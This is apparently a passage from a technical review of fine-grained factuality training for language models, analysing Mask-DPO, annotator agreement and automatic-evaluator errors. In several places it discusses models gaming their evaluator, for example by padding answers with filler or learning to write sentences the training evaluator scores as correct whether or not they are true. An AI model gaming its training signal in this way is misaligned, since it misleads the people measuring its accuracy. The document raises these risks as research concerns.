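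Even an entity span can be wider than the error. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, but a preference loss that applies the span's label to every token would also lower the probability of "born in". While training their detector, Obeso and colleagues gradually shift the loss from all tokens in a span to the highest-scoring one, so that the detector can learn which token is wrong.

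Entity labels also fit some errors badly. In "Marie Curie taught Albert Einstein", both people are real but the relation between them is false. In such cases the system sometimes marks a whole phrase, which catches the error but loses the clear boundaries that made entities attractive. Entity or minimal-error labels therefore suit text full of names, dates and figures, while false explanations and comparisons probably need a label on the clause or sentence.

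Gu and colleagues expected labels on clauses or phrases to work better than their own sentence labels, but noted a lack of annotators that could provide them. Such annotators now exist, yet neither *FARCA* nor *BALTO* compares sentence labels with span labels for long answers written from memory, where the choice matters most for factuality training.

### Sentences without facts

Some sentences, such as "I hope this helps", contain nothing to check. *ANAH* (2024), a benchmark of sentence-by-sentence annotations, labels them "No Fact". Its other three labels cover sentences without hallucinations, sentences that contradict the reference document, and sentences that cannot be verified against it. *ANAH-v2* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter annotator that produces Mask-DPO's labels, uses the same four classes. But Mask-DPO treats "No Fact" sentences as hallucination-free, both in choosing pairs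 and in deciding which sentences enter the loss.

Counting filler as true can reward empty sentences in two ways. First, it can change which answer is chosen. An answer with two true and two false sentences scores 50%, but adding two sentences of filler raises its score to 67%. The padded answer is then chosen over one with three true sentences and two false ones, which scores 60%. Second, Mask-DPO treats filler like a true sentence during training, raising its probability in a chosen answer and leaving it out of the loss in a rejected one. In ordinary DPO, the upward and downward pushes on a stock phrase that is equally common in both answers would roughly cancel.

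The published figures are consistent with some padding. After training, the number of hallucination-free sentences in the 177 test answers rose from 461 to about 548, but the number of supported claims per answer, as measured by FActScore, barely changed (5.95 before, 5.90 after). The two evaluators use different units and methods, which could also explain the difference. Gu and colleagues print one pair of answers from before and after training, about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant. The later answer includes the phrase "some key facts", repeats that the object is culturally important and ends with a line hoping that the explanation helps. This is only one example, and the original answer was repetitive too.

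A safer rule is to treat fact-free text as neutral. Li and colleagues neither reward nor penalize tokens outside checkable claims. Xie and colleagues also remove fact-free sentences before extracting claims, but tokens without a claim keep the whole answer's credit, so filler in a good answer is still rewarded. Huang and Chen's formula divides by the number of claims in the sentence, so a sentence with no claims has no defined score and a trainer must add a rule for it. None of these rules stops a model from padding an answer with trivial truths, such as "Marie Curie was a scientist", because those contain a fact.

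### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Vienna. She grew up speaking German at home." Both sentences are false, but the second is a reasonable continuation of the first. The sentence-level losses of Gu and colleagues and of Huang and Chen both use the probability of a sentence given everything before it, $\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})$. Labeling the second sentence as bad therefore makes the model less likely to mention German after it has written "Vienna", but does not directly make "Vienna" less likely. If labeling the first sentence as bad makes "Vienna" unlikely, the model will seldom produce the context in which the second label matters.

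Labels on dependent sentences can be misleading in both directions. Suppose a biography wrongly places Marie Curie in Vienna and then says, "She went to school there." The evaluator rewrites this as "Marie Curie went to school in Vienna", so the original mistake makes a second claim false. An answer that elaborates on one error then scores worse than an answer that makes the same error and changes the subject. If the biography adds "The city lies on the Danube", that sentence is true and earns a reward, although it is there only because of the mistake. Masking the Vienna sentence removes it from the loss but does not remove this dependence, because its words remain in the context of every later sentence.

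Penalizing the continuation might still help if it made the model more likely to correct itself, but the label contains no correction to learn from. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, SENTINEL, from work on models that describe images. It builds preference pairs from single sentences, taking their context into account, to intervene before later sentences build on a hallucination.

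With labels on single sentences, a trainer could also ask the evaluator whether each false sentence would still be false if the sentences before it were true. If not, the trainer could leave that sentence out of the loss and penalize only the one where the error began.

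## What finer labels cost and how far annotators agree

Annotators need more time per answer to label sentences or spans than to rank whole answers. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected both kinds of label from the same workers on the same questions. Each question came with Wikipedia passages to check the answer against. In the detailed task, a worker read one answer, marked every span that was irrelevant, repetitive or not backed by the passages, noted missing information, and rewrote the answer to fix the errors. In the ranking task, a worker read four answers to the same question and compared all six pairs. Each task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 on average, so workers spent about four times as long per answer on the detailed task.

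At that rate, either kind of label cost about $4,700 for the 2,853 training questions. The ranking task produced 14,981 pairs without ties, at about 31 cents a pair. The detailed task produced 5,011 sentences with a usable verdict on factual accuracy, at about 94 cents a sentence. The 94 cents is an overestimate for factuality alone, because annotators used the same six minutes per question to label the relevance of shorter passages (about 15,400 labels in total), judge completeness and write a corrected answer.

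Workers ranked the answers on every kind of error they could find, so the pairs are not factuality labels either. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* cites evidence that existing human preference data often fails to reflect factuality, even where the instructions told annotators to consider it. To get a factuality ranking, a trainer would have to ask annotators a narrower question, and they would probably have to check the individual claims to answer it.

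The supplied passages also kept the price down, since workers did not have to search for evidence. Huang and Chen cite an estimate by Min and colleagues that checking a long answer claim by claim costs $4. Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of about 8,000 questions to train Mask-DPO, so having people label them all at that price would have cost about $1 million.

Detailed labels may be worth a higher price if training needs fewer of them. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) studies models that describe images. Annotators replaced the wrong segments in 1,400 answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. A model trained on 200 of these answers hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many whole-answer rankings. At Wu and colleagues' prices, one marked and corrected answer costs as much as six ranked pairs, so the corrections would still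 have been cheaper. This estimate is rough because checking an image is different work from checking a passage. The comparison may also favour the corrections because the corrected answers came from the same model that was then trained on them, while the rankings came from another project.

The price per answer leaves out the work of finding and supervising annotators. Wu and colleagues set a five-question test, reviewed about 70 submissions by hand, accepted 15 workers and kept monitoring their labels. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields at $25 an hour. Two people labelled each answer independently, and a third review followed when their labels differed considerably. The dataset contains 17,790 answers, written by six models from supplied documents, with 14,289 marked spans. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth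 as the only public dataset of answers based on retrieved documents with human labels fine enough to test a detector token by token. For its second dataset, which has only sentence labels from GPT-4o, the paper copies each sentence's label onto all of its tokens.

### Agreement on answers, sentences and spans

RAGTruth reports agreement at two levels on the same answers, which is rare. Its two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time at the answer level and 78.8% at the span level. Part of that gap would arise even if both annotators saw the same error. In the biography of Marie Curie, one might mark "Oxford" and the other "held a professorship at Oxford". They would agree that the answer contains a hallucination and that it is in the same sentence, but their spans would differ.

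Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when two workers each labelled 300 answers. The workers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but for 92% of sentences they agreed on whether the sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore train their factuality reward on sentences, although the workers had marked spans.

Annotators for RAGTruth agreed more on whole answers than on their parts, but the whole-answer label only records whether an answer contains any hallucination. A preference is harder to judge, because the annotator has to weigh the flaws of one answer against those of another. Wu and colleagues report that their workers agreed less on pairwise preferences than on any of the detailed labels, and attribute the difference to the more concrete definitions in the detailed task. Yu and colleagues also found that annotators often could not agree on a ranking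 when each answer had its own strengths and mistakes.

A more recent study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), reproduced five training methods. To check their automatic evaluator, two team members independently labelled 300 claims extracted from model answers. They saw each claim in context, with up to ten web search results and, for biographies, up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article. They could use only this evidence, and they counted a claim as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it.

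| Annotators | Unit | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | answer | any hallucination? | 91.8% | – |
| Niu and colleagues | span | which words? | 78.8% | – |
| Wu and colleagues | sentence | any factual error? | 92% | – |
| Wu and colleagues | part of a sentence | irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | 83% | – |
| Wu and colleagues | answer | complete? | 85% | – |
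| Amatya and colleagues | claim | supported by web results? | 78% | 0.50 |
| Amatya and colleagues | claim | supported by Wikipedia? | 82% | 0.64 |
| Amatya and colleagues | claim | relevant to the prompt? | 84% | 0.54 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

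Percentage agreement cannot be compared with kappa, and two percentages cannot safely be compared with each other, because chance agreement depends on how common errors are. If two annotators each mark a random 3% of an answer's tokens as hallucinated, they will agree on 94% of the tokens because both leave most of the text unmarked, but kappa will be zero. For sentences, 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82 if 32% of sentences contain an error, as in Wu and colleagues' training labels, but only 0.56 if 10% do. In Amatya and colleagues' last two rows, annotators agreed more often on relevance than on Wikipedia support, but kappa is lower for relevance because chance explains more of that agreement.

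The agreement between RAGTruth's two annotators on whole answers would correspond to a kappa of about 0.83 if each flagged 43% of answers, as the final labels do. Their span agreement cannot be converted to kappa in this way, because annotators can mark any stretch of text, which leaves no fixed list of items to agree on. Span agreement also depends on whether a partial overlap counts as a match.

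Annotators who read an answer the same way can still disagree if the definition of an error is unclear. Niu and colleagues count a detail as a hallucination if the supplied documents do not mention it, even if it may be true, and give such spans an extra mark so that users can treat them differently. Using these labels to train a model that answers from memory, while ignoring the extra mark, would penalize true statements. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) labels sentences in document-based answers as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. It counts supplementary sentences as faithful but not unmentioned ones, so annotators also have to agree on that distinction.

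### Automatic labels and the claims they reject

Most factuality training avoids these costs by using automatic labels. Huang and Chen's evaluator uses GPT-3.5 and a copy of Wikipedia. They estimate that a full evaluation of a trained model costs $25 in API fees, about the price of checking six answers by hand.

Finer labels also take almost no extra work with automatic evaluators, which must already label an answer's claims to compute its factual precision. Huang and Chen's evaluator splits the answer into sentences before extracting claims, so each verdict is already linked to a sentence. A response-level method produces the same verdicts but keeps only the total. Extra work is needed only if the trainer requires the exact words behind a claim. With automatic labels, whether finer training is worthwhile therefore depends mainly on whether the labels are accurate enough.

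Agreement between evaluators is a weak test of accuracy. Huang and Chen compared their evaluator with SAFE, which uses Google Search. The two systems' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. But two systems can produce similar counts while disagreeing about which claims are false. That disagreement is harmless for ranking answers but not for labelling sentences.

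Tests with planted errors can also overstate the accuracy of an automatic labeller. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on HaluEval, a benchmark with hallucinations that a model produced on request, and it reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 99.6%. The same approach reached only 66% to 69% on benchmarks with naturally occurring hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues' entity labeller found about 81% of planted errors, so it may miss more errors in ordinary answers.

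Amatya and colleagues tested their evaluator, VERISCORE, which checks each claim against ten web search results, on ordinary model output. The two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of claims. VERISCORE agreed with one annotator 80% of the time and with the other 75%, about as often as they agreed with each other. On the 203 claims where the annotators agreed, VERISCORE matched them 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The 84% excludes every claim the annotators disputed, so it isn't directly comparable with the 78%.

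VERISCORE was much more reliable when it accepted claims than when it rejected them. Annotators agreed with 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its rejections, judging that the evidence supported the other 35% of rejected claims. The 65% includes claims for which the evidence was inconclusive, because the study counted "cannot tell" as unsupported. A rejection therefore often means that the evaluator did not find good evidence, and some correctly rejected claims may still be true.

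Wrongly rejected claims matter little for a method that only rewards accepted claims. If a method also penalizes rejected claims, about a third of the penalties would fall on supported statements. The untrained model in the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, made an average of 27.6 claims per biography, of which VERISCORE accepted 12.0 and rejected 15.6. If the audit's rates applied to these biographies, about 5.5 of the rejected claims would be supported, while only 0.4 of the accepted ones would be unsupported. Training with penalties would then penalize roughly one in three supported claims.

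The rates for a real training set may differ from these. Amatya and colleagues sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, so off-topic claims are overrepresented. Rejections made up half of the original sample, but the published percentages imply that they made up only about 80 of the 203 claims the annotators agreed on. The annotators therefore disputed or left unlabelled more rejected claims than accepted ones, and the evaluator may be even less reliable on the claims that were disputed or unlabelled.

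The true claims that an evaluator rejects are probably not random. Facts about obscure people, or details that few web pages mention, are harder to confirm. A model penalized for them would learn to leave out true but poorly documented information, and its score from the same evaluator would rise as if it had become more accurate. Li and colleagues' experiment with corrupted labels also suggests, but does not establish, that penalizing true claims does more harm than missing errors.

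A trainer can limit the damage from wrong labels by penalizing only claims that the evidence contradicts and leaving unsettled ones out of the loss. The trainer can also search again for evidence on rejected claims only, which takes fewer searches than repeating every check. The effect of a wrong label also depends on the training method. If the evaluator marks a true sentence as false, Mask-DPO penalizes that sentence only if it is in the rejected answer.

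Switching to Wikipedia would not solve the problem. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article, annotators confirmed 76% of the evaluator's acceptances and 78% of its rejections. The errors are balanced, but the labels now show only whether one article supports the claim. Those articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, so even a correct "not supported" label is weaker evidence that a claim is false.

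Errors can also arise when claims are extracted, before the evaluator judges them. When Amatya and colleagues ran VERISCORE twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims, and the study's examples include bare song titles that VERISCORE had counted as supported. Averaging over an answer hides much of this variation, but in claim-level training it affects which claims have labels.

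### How much noise each use can tolerate

If an evaluator labels each sentence correctly 85% of the time, it gets an average of 1.5 labels wrong in a ten-sentence answer. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten labels are right is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%.

The same labels can still rank answers well. If one answer has nine true sentences and the other has three, the evaluator counts on average 7.8 true sentences in the first and 3.6 in the second. The better answer scores lower only 0.3% of the time, because many labeling errors would have to favor the worse answer. Ranking uses only the totals, where errors partly cancel, but a loss on individual sentences trains the model in the wrong direction on each mislabeled sentence. Finer-grained training therefore needs more accurate labels than ranking does to get close to its ideal result.

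Even a perfect ranking pushes some sentences the wrong way, so a trainer with noisy labels should not always prefer ranking. The table compares three approaches for answers of ten sentences. The two middle columns show how often the labels reverse the ranking or produce a tie. The last three show the share of pushes in the wrong direction, assuming the trainer ranked the pair correctly using separate labels.

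| True sentences in each answer | Reversed | Tied | Wrong pushes: whole answers | Wrong pushes: each sentence by its label | Wrong pushes: masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 0.3% | 1% | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| 7 and 5 | 11% | 16% | 40% | 15% | 11% |
| 6 and 5 | 22% | 23% | 45% | 15% | 13% |

Whole-answer training does worst in every row, even with a perfect ranking. By the earlier formula, it pushes a share $(1-g)/2$ of sentences the wrong way when the answers' precision differs by $g$. Pushing each sentence by its own label gets $1-a$ wrong, where $a$ is the accuracy of the labels. Sentence labels are therefore better on this count when

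$$a>\frac{1+g}{2}.$$

The threshold is 80% for the first pair and 60% for the second. At the audit's rates, about 79% of the verdicts on the biographies above would be right, which is slightly below the threshold for pairs with a very large gap but high enough for closer pairs. However, the formula treats all wrong pushes as equally harmful, and nearly all of the mistakes in the audit would count against true claims.

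Masking pushes the fewest sentences in the wrong direction because a sentence enters the loss only if it is labeled true in the chosen answer or false in the rejected one. In the first pair, the evaluator could cause a wrong push only by mislabeling the one false sentence in the chosen answer or any of the three true sentences in the rejected answer.

This advantage shrinks if the trainer uses the same labels to choose answers and build the mask. Suppose a trainer samples 32 answers, each with five true and five false sentences, and keeps the one with the most sentences labelled true. If the labels are 85% accurate, there is a 94% chance that the chosen answer has at least seven sentences labelled true. At least two of those must be false, and training will make them more likely. Real samples differ in quality, which reduces the effect, but choosing by score always favours answers whose labels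 are too generous. Using a second evaluator for the mask would help, as long as it did not make the same mistakes.

Having three annotators label each sentence and taking the majority vote triples the cost of annotation but raises accuracy. If each annotator labels 85% of sentences correctly, the majority is right on 94%, and the share of ten-sentence answers with no wrong label rises from 20% to 53%. A cheaper option is to discard labels on which two evaluators disagree. If each is 85% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on about 75% of sentences, and 97% of those labels are correct. *Optimising Factual Consistency* applies this kind of filter to whole summaries, keeping only pairs that all of its automatic metrics rank in the same order.

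These calculations all assume that mistakes are independent, which is probably too optimistic. For example, an evaluator that confuses two people with the same name can misjudge most of a biography. In the extreme case, the evaluator gets every label wrong in 15% of answers and every label right in the rest. Its average accuracy is still 85%, but the answer with nine true sentences now loses to the answer with three true sentences 15% of the time instead of 0.3%.

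Systematic labeling errors are also harder to average out over a training set than random ones. Chen and colleagues found that label errors that depended on an example's content made hallucination detectors significantly worse, while random errors did not have the same effect. They tested detectors, not preference training, but preference training runs the same risk if an evaluator keeps rejecting obscure truths. More examples would then reinforce the bias, and a second evaluator would help only if it could find evidence that the first one missed.

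## Masking the sentences that point the wrong way

Mask-DPO uses the same preference pairs as response-level training but applies the loss to only some of their sentences. It raises the probability of true sentences in the chosen answer and lowers that of false sentences in the rejected one. DPO would push false sentences in the chosen answer and true sentences in the rejected one in the wrong direction, so Mask-DPO keeps them in the text but excludes them from the loss. Gu and colleagues trained the same model with and without this mask, so their experiments test fairly directly whether sentence labels help.

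### Building a masked pair

For each training question, Gu and colleagues sample 32 answers from the model being trained, at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. ANAH-v2 labels every sentence by comparing it with a reference document. An answer's score is the share of its sentences without hallucinations. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.

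A filter discards a pair if its two answers are identical, if the chosen answer contains nothing true, or if the rejected answer contains nothing false. The last two rules ensure that each answer contributes at least one sentence to the loss. If the rejected answer had no errors, training would raise the probability of the chosen answer's true sentences without any false sentences to compare them against.

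The training set has 8,046 questions, and the annotator has to label about 257,000 answers to them, though training uses at most 16,092. The untrained model averaged 5.3 sentences per answer on the test questions. At that length, the annotator would have to label about 1.4 million sentences. Choosing the pairs already requires these labels, so masking adds almost no work. But every question needs a reference document, which limits the method to topics that have one.

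Gu and colleagues trained for three passes over the data on eight A100 GPUs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64. They give no value for $\beta$, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one.

### The masked loss

Let $a_i=0$ if the annotator finds no hallucination in sentence $i$ and $a_i=1$ if it finds one. Write $r_i$ for the log-ratio of that sentence, given the prompt and all the sentences before it. Mask-DPO adds up only the log-ratios it wants to train on:

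$$M_w=\sum_{i:\,a^w_i=0} r^w_i,\qquad M_l=\sum_{j:\,a^l_j=1} r^l_j,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta M_w-\beta M_l\right)\right].$$

The first sum covers the true sentences of the chosen answer and the second covers the false sentences of the rejected one. If every sentence of the chosen answer is true and every sentence of the rejected answer is false, the formula is the same as DPO's.

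In the two biographies of Marie Curie, the true sentences of the chosen answer have log-ratios of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.0. The false sentences of the rejected answer have log-ratios of −0.6 and −0.4, which sum to −1.0. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (1.0 + 1.0) = 0.20, and the shared factor is 0.1 × σ(−0.20) = 0.0450.

| Sentence | True? | Factor under DPO | Factor under Mask-DPO |
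|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 1: born in Warsaw | true | +0.0435 | +0.0450 |
| Chosen 2: physics prize, 1903 | true | +0.0435 | +0.0450 |
| Chosen 3: professorship at Oxford | false | +0.0435 | 0 |
| Chosen 4: died in 1934 | true | +0.0435 | +0.0450 |
| Rejected 1: chemistry prize, 1911 | true | −0.0435 | 0 |
| Rejected 2: born in Vienna | false | −0.0435 | −0.0450 |
| Rejected 3: discovered uranium | false | −0.0435 | −0.0450 |

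Training now uses five of the seven sentences. The factor on those five is only 3% larger, because the margin no longer includes the 0.06 that came from the two wrong pushes. The mask therefore changes which sentences training pushes but hardly changes how hard it pushes them. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* instead changes the strength of the push, by subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from the margin when the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is not. If a labeller classified the two Curie biographies this way, $\lambda=1$ would raise the factor from 0.0435 to 0.0677 for all seven sentences, including the two that DPO pushes the wrong way.

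The mask also changes the effect of sentences that both answers share. Suppose both biographies had opened with "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." The sentence would have the same log-ratio in both answers, so in DPO the two would cancel and leave the loss unchanged. Mask-DPO keeps the sentence in the chosen answer and drops it from the rejected one, so training would raise its probability. With a false shared opening, the masking would be reversed and training would lower its probability. Answers sampled from one model often resemble each other, so this effect could account for a good part of the difference between the two methods, though Gu and colleagues do not measure it.

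### What the mask leaves alone

A masked sentence stays in the context for later ones, so Mask-DPO raises the probability of "She died in 1934" even when it follows a false sentence saying that Curie held a professorship at Oxford. Deleting the false sentence before training would avoid this, but the remaining text would no longer be an answer the model wrote.

The probability of a left-out sentence can also change, because every sentence depends on the same parameters. The Oxford sentence resembles the true sentences around it in style and subject, so an update that makes those more likely may make it more likely too. Since training improves answers even on topics absent from the training data, it very probably also affects a left-out sentence within a training answer. This loss also has no term that keeps the left-out sentence's probability close to the reference model's.

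The annotator marked the Oxford sentence as false, but Mask-DPO uses that label only to ignore the sentence, not to make it less likely. Training directly lowers the error's probability only if the error also appears in a rejected answer.

Masking also removes DPO's theoretical justification. In the token-level account, the intermediate values cancel over a complete answer but generally not over a selection of sentences, so the masked loss no longer corresponds to maximizing a reward minus a penalty for drift. It is better understood as an edit to DPO's gradient, and the evidence for it is experimental. Masking doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either, because the loss still depends only on a difference between log-ratios.

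### When the annotator is wrong

A labelling mistake does limited damage under a mask because the label only determines whether training changes a sentence's probability. Whether that probability goes up or down depends on how the two answers were ranked.

| Sentence | Annotator's mistake | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, in the chosen answer | labels it false | up | no push |
| False, in the chosen answer | labels it true | up | up |
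| True, in the rejected answer | labels it false | down | down |
| False, in the rejected answer | labels it true | down | no push |

Masking removes a useful training signal in two of the four cases and leaves DPO's error in place in the other two. It never pushes a sentence in the opposite direction from DPO.

How accurate do the labels have to be? Suppose DPO would push a share $w$ of the sentences in a pair the wrong way, and the annotator labels a share $a$ of sentences correctly, whether they are true or false. Among the sentences that remain after masking, the share of wrong pushes is

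$$\frac{(1-a)\,w}{(1-a)\,w+a\,(1-w)}.$$

This is smaller than $w$ whenever $a$ is above one half, so labels improve the mix as long as they are more accurate than a coin toss. If the annotator's accuracy differs between true and false sentences, the two accuracies must add up to more than 100% for the labels to help.

*ANAH-v2* reports an accuracy of 89.55% on its own test set. If two answers have ten sentences each, with eight true in the chosen answer and three in the rejected one, DPO pushes 15 sentences in the right direction and 5 in the wrong one. With 90% accurate labels, the mask removes an average of 4.5 wrong pushes and 1.5 right ones, so under 4% of the remaining pushes are wrong. The real figure is probably higher, because the same labels also select the answers. If the annotator misjudges a whole answer, the mask can keep most of the wrong pushes and remove most of the right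 ones.

### The same training with and without the mask

For the key comparison, Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without the mask, kept everything else the same, and tested both versions on the 177 questions about new topics. ANAH-v2 counts sentences over the whole test set, while FActScore counts claims per answer. The figures for the trained models are averages of five replications.

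| | Untrained | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2: correct sentences | 461 | 446.6 | 547.6 |
| ANAH-v2: incorrect sentences | 476 | 206 | 161.4 |
| ANAH-v2: score | 49.19% | 68.44% | 77.53% |
| FActScore: supported claims | 5.95 | 5.71 | 5.90 |
| FActScore: unsupported claims | 21.29 | 18.98 | 18.59 |
| FActScore: score | 19.43% | 23.43% | 25.56% |

According to ANAH-v2, DPO improved the model almost entirely by removing errors. It cut incorrect sentences by more than half but also slightly reduced the number of correct ones. Mask-DPO removed another 45 incorrect sentences and added 101 correct ones. This fits the reason for masking, which is to stop DPO from penalizing true sentences in rejected answers.

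However, the counts are too unstable to support much of that argument. When Gu and colleagues sampled the training answers for Mask-DPO at a temperature of 0.75 instead of 0.8, the trained model wrote 733 correct sentences and 219 incorrect ones. That small change added more correct sentences than the mask did, while the score barely changed (76.02%). Some of the extra sentences under the mask may also be filler, since the number of correct sentences rose by 23% but supported claims per answer rose by only 3%.

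### Why the second evaluator finds a smaller gain

The mask adds nine points under ANAH-v2 but only two under FActScore. One possible reason is that ANAH-v2 is used in both training and evaluation, so a model can learn to write sentences that ANAH-v2 scores as correct, whether or not they are true. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe their results as "somewhat exaggerated", but argue that the effect is not serious because scores also rise under FActScore.

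They also point to a comparison with FactTune, which they applied to the same model. FactTune chooses its pairs with FActScore and trains with ordinary DPO. If models mainly learn to score well on the evaluator that chose their pairs, FactTune should score higher on FActScore than the unmasked DPO run, whose pairs were chosen with ANAH-v2. It scored slightly lower, 22.67% against 23.43%, but a difference of less than a point is weak evidence. On ANAH-v2, FactTune scored 56.83% and the unmasked DPO run 68.44%. Neither run used a mask, and this gap is larger than the one the mask produced. If the evaluator is the main difference between the two runs, as Gu and colleagues believe, choosing a good one may matter more than masking.

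FActScore may also understate improvements. It gives the untrained model 19%, while ANAH-v2 gives it 49%, partly because FActScore scores claims instead of sentences. If its source omits many true claims, a model that makes more true claims gets only part of the credit. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

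The mask accounts for a similar share of the total gain from training under both evaluators. Under ANAH-v2, Mask-DPO improves on the untrained model by 28.3 points, of which 9.1 (32%) come from adding the mask. Under FActScore, it improves by 6.1 points, of which 2.1 (35%) come from the mask. Whatever makes the gains smaller under FActScore therefore reduces them by about the same proportion for DPO and Mask-DPO, so the mask in particular doesn't seem to exploit ANAH-v2's mistakes.

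The two-point gain is uncertain. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the difference between two independent averages over 177 answers has a standard error of about 2.1 points, roughly the size of the gain. The true standard error is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but Gu and colleagues publish no confidence intervals. The percentages are presumably averages of the scores for each answer. Pooling the supported and unsupported claims from all answers instead gives 23.1% for DPO and 24.1% for Mask-DPO, a gain of one point.

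### Biographies

Gu and colleagues had the trained model write 183 biographies to test whether the improvement extended to another kind of text. They scored the biographies only with FActScore, because ANAH-v2 had not been trained to annotate them.

| Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
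| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 23.58 | 31.59 | 40.47% |

Mask-DPO halved the number of unsupported claims but also cut the number of supported ones by more than a quarter. The trained model's precision is close to that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but its biographies contain about half as many supported claims. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much recall matters, and F1@K can take recall into account.

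The biography results also give little evidence about masking itself. The table has no unmasked DPO run with pairs chosen by ANAH-v2, and FactTune differs from Mask-DPO in both its evaluator and its loss, so Mask-DPO's 1.4-point lead over FactTune could come from either. On the other test set, ANAH-v2's pairs did better than FactTune's even without a mask, so the pairs may explain some or all of the lead.

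### Which answers to train on

Masking does not make up for training on unsuitable answers. When Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers from another model, InternLM2-7B, the trained model scored 59.43% instead of 77.53%. In a third version, Llama wrote the chosen answers with the reference document in its prompt and the rejected answers without it. The chosen answers should have been more accurate, but the trained model scored 39.43%, ten points below its score before training. It also wrote much more, with 877 correct sentences and 1,347 incorrect ones on the same 177 questions.

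Lin and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with ordinary DPO, where errors in the chosen answers could have contributed. Errors are an unlikely cause here because the mask leaves out the ones the annotator finds. That leaves the cause Lin and colleagues suspected, unfamiliar facts in the chosen answers. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the two prompts, but under either explanation, being true is not enough to make a sentence a good training target.

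The sampling temperature also had a large effect. Mask-DPO scored 65.30% at a temperature of 0.25, 67.96% at 0.5, and 74.24% at 1.0. The score at 0.25 was lower than that of DPO without a mask at the standard setting. Low temperatures produce similar answers, so the best of 32 is probably not much better than the worst. If the samples vary little, raising the temperature may therefore help more than adding a mask.

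### New topics or more questions

Gu and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, first by reducing the number of topics and then by asking fewer questions about each one.

| Topics | Questions per topic | Training questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 3 | 2,682 | 65.04% |
| 2,682 | 1 | 2,682 | 69.03% |
| 1,788 | 3 | 5,364 | 71.56% |
| 2,682 | 2 | 5,364 | 73.03% |
| 2,682 | 3 | 8,046 | 77.53% |

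Spreading the same number of questions over more topics raised the score by four points in the smaller sets and one and a half in the larger ones. The score was still rising at the full dataset size. The amount of data mattered about as much as the mask, since Mask-DPO with a third of the topics scored lower than DPO with all of them.

Gu and colleagues suggest an explanation for the improvement on unseen topics: a model stores topics in a kind of network and hallucinates when it confuses a topic with its neighbours. Training on one topic would then help the model tell nearby topics apart. They tested this by splitting the training topics into two halves, one closer to the test topics in the model's own internal representations and one further away. Training on the near half gave 73.43% and on the far half 68.94%, while two random halves differed by only half a point. The near half had almost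 no advantage when they measured distance with another model's representations. The result suggests that a trainer should choose topics close to those users will ask about, though each figure comes from a single split of the data.

When Gu and colleagues repeated their best-of-256 sampling with the trained model, it scored 94.09%, against 80.98% for the untrained model. They take this as a sign that training changed the model's knowledge and not just its preferences among answers. But the gap was 13 points, down from 23 with one sample. A model that had only learned to leave out risky details would also stay ahead, because the score is a share of sentences and does not count omissions.

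### Mathematics, code and fluency

Training on factual questions could damage other abilities, so Gu and colleagues ran five standard tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Test | Subject | Before | After Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 84.91 | 86.20 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 52.72 | 47.68 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 26.77 | 31.82 |
| HumanEval | programming | 70.73 | 68.29 |
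| MBPP | programming | 71.21 | 70.04 |

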